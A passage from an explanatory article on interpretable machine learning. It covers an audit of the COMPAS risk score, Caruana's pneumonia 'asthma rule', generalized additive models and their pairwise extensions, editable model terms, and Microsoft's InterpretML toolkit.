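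COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, was the harder case. The researchers used a sample of fewer than 7,000 people, drawn from records that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The copy and the outcome model agreed closely about prior offences and about ages 20 to 70. They disagreed elsewhere:

- The copy gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, whereas the outcomes put the youngest people at the highest risk.
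- It rated African Americans as riskier, and white people as less risky, than the outcomes supported.
- It rated women as riskier than the outcomes supported, and men as less risky.

Tan and colleagues warned that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, in which case the real gap between racial groups could be larger than the one they measured. The evidence on people aged 18 to 20 and on women is limited, because they made up only 3% and 19% of the sample.

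The copy's typical error was about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and a random forest did no better. To find out why, the researchers tested for missing features. Suppose COMPAS used employment history, which also affects reoffending, and the table lacked it. The copy and the model predicting reoffending would then tend to be wrong about the same people, so their errors would be correlated. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and roughly zero for the other three scores in the study. Adding 3,000 more people with COMPAS scores reduced the copy's error only from 2.0 to 1.98, which also suggests missing features more than a lack of data.

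This limits what the audit can prove about COMPAS. If the score uses a feature that the table lacks and that differs between racial groups, the copy may attribute that feature's effect to race. The race curve is therefore evidence of a disparity in the scores, but it can't establish that COMPAS takes race as an input. Leaving race out of a model also doesn't make it unbiased, since income, education and other features can stand in for race. Tan and colleagues argued that the omission mainly makes bias harder to find, so they kept race and sex in their copies. They also offered innocent explanations for some of the differences, for example that COMPAS may be too simple to capture how age combines with other features, but choosing between such explanations takes further tests.

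### Copying language models

Distillation now raises a different question of secrecy, because a developer can train a language model on the answers of a competitor's model. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, describes a way to check for such copying. The owner of the original model must first search its logs for questions that may have been used for copying, then give them to an auditor. The auditor puts the questions to the original model, collects its written reasoning and examines how the suspect model handles the same material. This produces a verdict with a p-value, which measures how easily chance could have produced the evidence. One version of the method uses the probabilities the suspect model gives to each possible next token, which the auditor can see for any model whose weights are public, and the other uses only the text the suspect model writes.

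## Intelligible models at Microsoft Research

Caruana's interest in readable models goes back to the pneumonia records he had used for multitask learning. His neural network made the most accurate predictions, but he advised against using it on patients because nobody could check what it had learned. At Microsoft Research he looked for an equally accurate model that a doctor could inspect.

### The asthma rule

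The network's lead on these records was small. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight models, including a network that Caruana trained, in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997). The death rates among the patients each model rated safest were within one percentage point of each other. They estimated that it would take about 450,000 patients, on average, to show a reliable difference between one of the other models and logistic regression, a standard method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results.

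The network did better on a second set of pneumonia patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 others. A network that used multitask learning and a ranking method performed best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives an AUC of 0.86 for the networks on one of the project's two data sets, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

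Another group in the project was working on a program that learns if-then rules. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) give the example of a rule that predicts low risk if a patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen reading above 47.5. According to Caruana's later accounts, the program one night produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers the chance of dying from pneumonia. Neither the 1995 paper nor the 1997 comparison includes this rule.

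The project's doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor, but they thought the lower death rate among asthmatics was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and often already have a doctor, so they seek help early. Hospitals then treat them as high-risk patients and may send them straight to intensive care. Caruana said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the asthmatics' chance of dying was almost half that of the other patients.

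The records covered only hospital patients. To use them to decide whom to treat at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume in 1997 that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma, because their low death rate depended on care they might not receive if they were predicted to be "low risk". Better data could not be collected, because it would be unethical to send seriously ill patients home at random.

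The rule learner revealed the pattern, and Caruana only assumed that his network had learned it too. The assumption is reasonable, because the network used the same records and logistic regression had also given asthma a negative weight. He thought he could fix that fault, for example by retraining without the asthmatics. He was more worried about similar faults that the rule learner had missed. Pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The researchers therefore preferred logistic regression, in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

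### A curve for each input

Logistic regression is easy to read because it is so limited. If the input is age in years, every extra year adds the same amount to the risk score, whether the patient is 30 or 80. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and β₀ is a baseline. Each f is a shape function, a curve that shows how much one input adds to or subtracts from the score. For yes-or-no outcomes, g(p) is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

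Statisticians invented GAMs in the 1980s and usually fitted them with smooth curves called splines. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, built the curves from small decision trees instead. Yin Lou and Johannes Gehrke were both at Cornell, and Lou fits Caruana's description of the intern with whom he started this work. For a numerical outcome, their method works as follows:

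1. Set every curve to zero.
2. Calculate the residual for each training record, meaning the true value minus the current prediction.
3. Train a small tree to predict the residuals from the first input alone, and add its output to that input's curve.
4. Recalculate the residuals and do the same for the second input, then the third, and so on.
5. Go through all the inputs again, many times, until the predictions stop improving on records kept out of training.

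Suppose a model underestimates a 75-year-old patient's hospital stay by 3 days. If the first tree adds 1 day for everyone over 70, the error falls to 2 days, and the next tree is fitted to that remaining error using pulse. The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but all the trees that use age add up to a single curve for age, so the model stays readable, unlike an ordinary boosted ensemble.

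The best version used trees with only two to four leaves, or end points, and averaged 100 of them at each step. Across 11 real data sets, its average error was about 5% lower than that of the spline GAMs. Linear models had errors 45% higher than the spline GAMs, while random forests had errors 16% lower, so the new method closed only part of the gap to the black-box models.

### Choosing pairs of inputs

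The remaining gap arose because a GAM can't represent interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. In the pneumonia records, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. No combination of one curve for age and one for cancer can reproduce that. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore added terms for selected pairs:

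g(p) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can inspect each pair of inputs as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the risk. Giles Hooker joined the three earlier authors for this paper, and the four called the resulting model a GA²M.

The difficulty is the number of pairs, which is 1,035 (46 × 45 / 2) for 46 inputs and about 8 million for 4,000. Their method for ranking them, FAST, starts from the residuals left after fitting the single-input curves. For each pair, it cuts each input once, which divides the patients into four groups, and predicts the average residual in each group. It scores the pair by how much the best two cuts reduce the squared error, with a larger reduction indicating a stronger interaction.

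For example, suppose the cuts are at age 65 and a pulse of 100. The average residual is +1 for young patients with a slow pulse and for old patients with a fast one, and −1 for the other two groups. If the groups are equally large, the residuals average zero at every age and at every pulse, so neither input helps alone, though together they explain a good deal. FAST keeps running totals so that it doesn't have to reread the records for each possible cut. In one test with 10,000 records, it ranked all the pairs in about 10 seconds, while a more accurate method by Daria Sorokina and colleagues took almost a week.

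Adding the pairs made the models nearly as accurate as random forests. Across ten data sets, their average error was 84% of a plain GAM's on problems with numerical outcomes and 81% on yes-or-no problems, compared with 83% and 79% for random forests. But some of these models contained as many as 1,000 pairs, far more heat maps than anyone would study closely. FAST can also pick the wrong pair when two inputs are strongly correlated, although further training tends to shrink the mistaken term.

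### Pneumonia and readmission

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues tried the method on the old pneumonia records and on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of leaving. The pneumonia model used 46 inputs, including age, existing illnesses, blood tests and X-ray findings, plus ten pairs of those inputs. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352. For the readmission model they had 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 inputs, including drugs, test results and earlier visits.

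| Model | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA²M came first on pneumonia and nearly tied with boosted trees on readmission. Its lead over logistic regression on pneumonia was only 0.014, and most of that came from how it handled numerical inputs. Logistic regression used ranges chosen by doctors, such as age bands, and the GA²M lost about 0.01 when it used them too. The table doesn't include the 1990s networks, but Caruana and colleagues put them about 0.02 above logistic regression, which would make them roughly as accurate as the GA²M.

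The asthma pattern appeared, as Caruana had expected. The paper reports that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suggests that the cause may be the same. In talks and interviews, Caruana adds heart disease, which the paper's discussion doesn't mention. He said on the podcast that the effect was even stronger than for asthma, because people who have had a heart attack reach hospital fastest. The rule learner hadn't found the patterns for heart disease or chest pain, so his worry in the 1990s about undetected patterns was justified. It is still unknown whether the old network had learned them.

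Another curve, for heart rate, was flat between 40 and 120 because the table had no readings in that range. The people who compiled it had entered 0 for every normal or missing value, which covered 91% of patients. The risk from age jumped at about 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump came from retirement and changes in insurance, and the second from different treatment of the very old, but they could not rule out overfitting.

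The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many to read one by one, so Caruana and his colleagues sorted the terms by how much each added to one patient's risk. One patient had a 93% predicted chance of readmission, and the four largest contributions all came from counts of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. This ranking explains a single prediction well, but a harmful pattern could go unnoticed in a term nobody has looked at.

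### Editing a model

Because a GAM adds its terms together, a doctor can change one and leave the others alone. In an invented example, the baseline log-odds are −2.2, a patient's age adds 0.9 and asthma subtracts 0.6:

−2.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = −1.9

The probability is 1 / (1 + e^1.9), or 13%. If the doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the total is −1.3 and the risk is 21%. If the doctor sets it to 0.3, the total is −1.0 and the risk is 27%.

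Deleting the asthma column before training would not have the same effect, because wheezing or chronic lung disease could stand in for asthma, as income can for race. Caruana therefore recommends keeping such columns in the data and correcting their curves after training.

The doctor can't determine from the records which of the three figures is right, because the records include no asthmatics who stayed at home. Scoring the model on test data, the usual check, doesn't help either. Caruana acknowledged on the podcast that a repaired model scores worse, because the test data still contain the pattern the doctor removed. The doctor therefore has to rely on medical judgment, and a wrong edit would be hard to detect without a trial.

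Whether to edit the model depends on its purpose. An insurer estimating how much money to set aside for next year's care should leave the asthma term unchanged, since asthmatics who get the usual treatment do survive more often. The term becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the same model to decide who gets that treatment.

### InterpretML and later collaborators

Harsha Nori led the work that turned the method into a tool other people could use. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a free Python package built around the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a faster implementation of the GA²M. The EBM learns in very small steps, so the order in which it visits the inputs hardly matters. Training is somewhat slower than for similar methods, but prediction is fast because the program only looks up a value on each curve and adds them. The package also includes methods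 for explaining black-box models. Microsoft Research's *Creating AI glass boxes*, which announced the release, suggested that users compare several explanations to judge how far to trust them.

Nori and colleagues reported AUCs for five data sets, and the EBM came first or tied for first on four. On 303 heart patients it scored 0.916, compared with 0.895 for logistic regression and 0.870 for XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program. On credit-card fraud XGBoost was slightly ahead, with 0.981 to the EBM's 0.975. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because every program ran with its default settings. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, scored 0.685 on the fraud data, probably more because of its settings than the method.

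In 2021 Nori, Caruana and others added differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the finished model. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* describes how they add random noise during training. The noise can distort a curve, but a user can correct the distortion by hand without weakening the privacy guarantee.

When a model includes pair terms, the same predictions can come from different combinations of curves and heat maps, so an effect that belongs to one input may be hidden in a pair. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2020), by Ben Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, presents a way to separate these effects. Suppose a heat map adds 1 to the score for patients who both smoke and have diabetes and 0 for everyone else, and the four combinations are equally common. Smokers then average 0.5 and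 non-smokers 0, so part of the effect belongs to smoking alone. The method moves 0.25 to the baseline and gives smoking its own curve, at +0.25 for smokers and −0.25 for non-smokers. Diabetes gets a matching curve. The heat map is left with +0.25 for patients with both or neither and −0.25 for patients with only one. Every prediction stays the same, but a doctor who edits the smoking curve now changes all of smoking's separate effect.

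Lengerich, Caruana and others also tried using language models to review GAMs. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), they gave a language model the curves of a GAM as text. It could summarise the curves, point out those that conflicted with medical knowledge and propose corrections. This could help with GAMs too large for a doctor to read in full. However, a famous case such as asthma would be a poor test, because the language model's training data may include it.

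In a 2025 extension that also deals with large models, Bosschieter, França and colleagues measured the importance of a group of inputs without retraining the model. A ranking of single terms may mislead because related inputs can each look minor but matter a great deal together. They applied the measure to symptoms of depression and to recovery from hip replacement.

### Caruana's views on safe use

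Caruana has drawn a general warning from the pneumonia project. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, he imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 and argued that the score can't settle whether it is safe to use.

He put the point more strongly to Sylvia in 2024, saying that every model ever trained on medical data has learned "a half a dozen things which are wrong". By "wrong" he meant patterns that are true of the records but unsuitable for the decision the model would inform. The pneumonia case supports the warning, and hospital records will often contain the effects of treatment. But he offered no survey of models to support "every" or "half a dozen".

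He also wants clinicians involved from the start, when researchers are still deciding which data to collect. He thinks they should help vet the model, and that its documentation should report false alarms and missed cases, much as a new drug's does. He doesn't expect doctors on the ward to study the curves. He said most want something like a traffic light and would look further only if the model's prediction differed sharply from their own judgment. Safety therefore depends mainly on the people who vet the model beforehand.

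Each curve shows exactly how the model uses an input, but not what would happen if someone changed that input. Caruana and colleagues warned in 2015 that the curves reflect correlation, and that adding or removing one input and retraining the model could change the other curves.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), which Caruana wrote with Chun-Hao Chang, Sarah Tan, Lengerich and Anna Goldenberg, found that different ways of fitting a GAM to the same data can be equally accurate and still produce different or even contradictory curves. Methods that relied on only a few inputs could miss patterns affecting small groups of patients. The researchers judged tree-based GAMs the most trustworthy overall. That favours the EBM, but a doctor who sees one convincing curve still can't assume that another good model would produce a similar one.

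Caruana's evidence that intelligible models can match black-box models comes from tabular data, where each column means something by itself. A doctor can learn a good deal from a curve for blood pressure but almost nothing from a curve for one pixel of an X-ray. The pneumonia model used X-rays only after people had reduced each image to entries such as whether a lung had collapsed.
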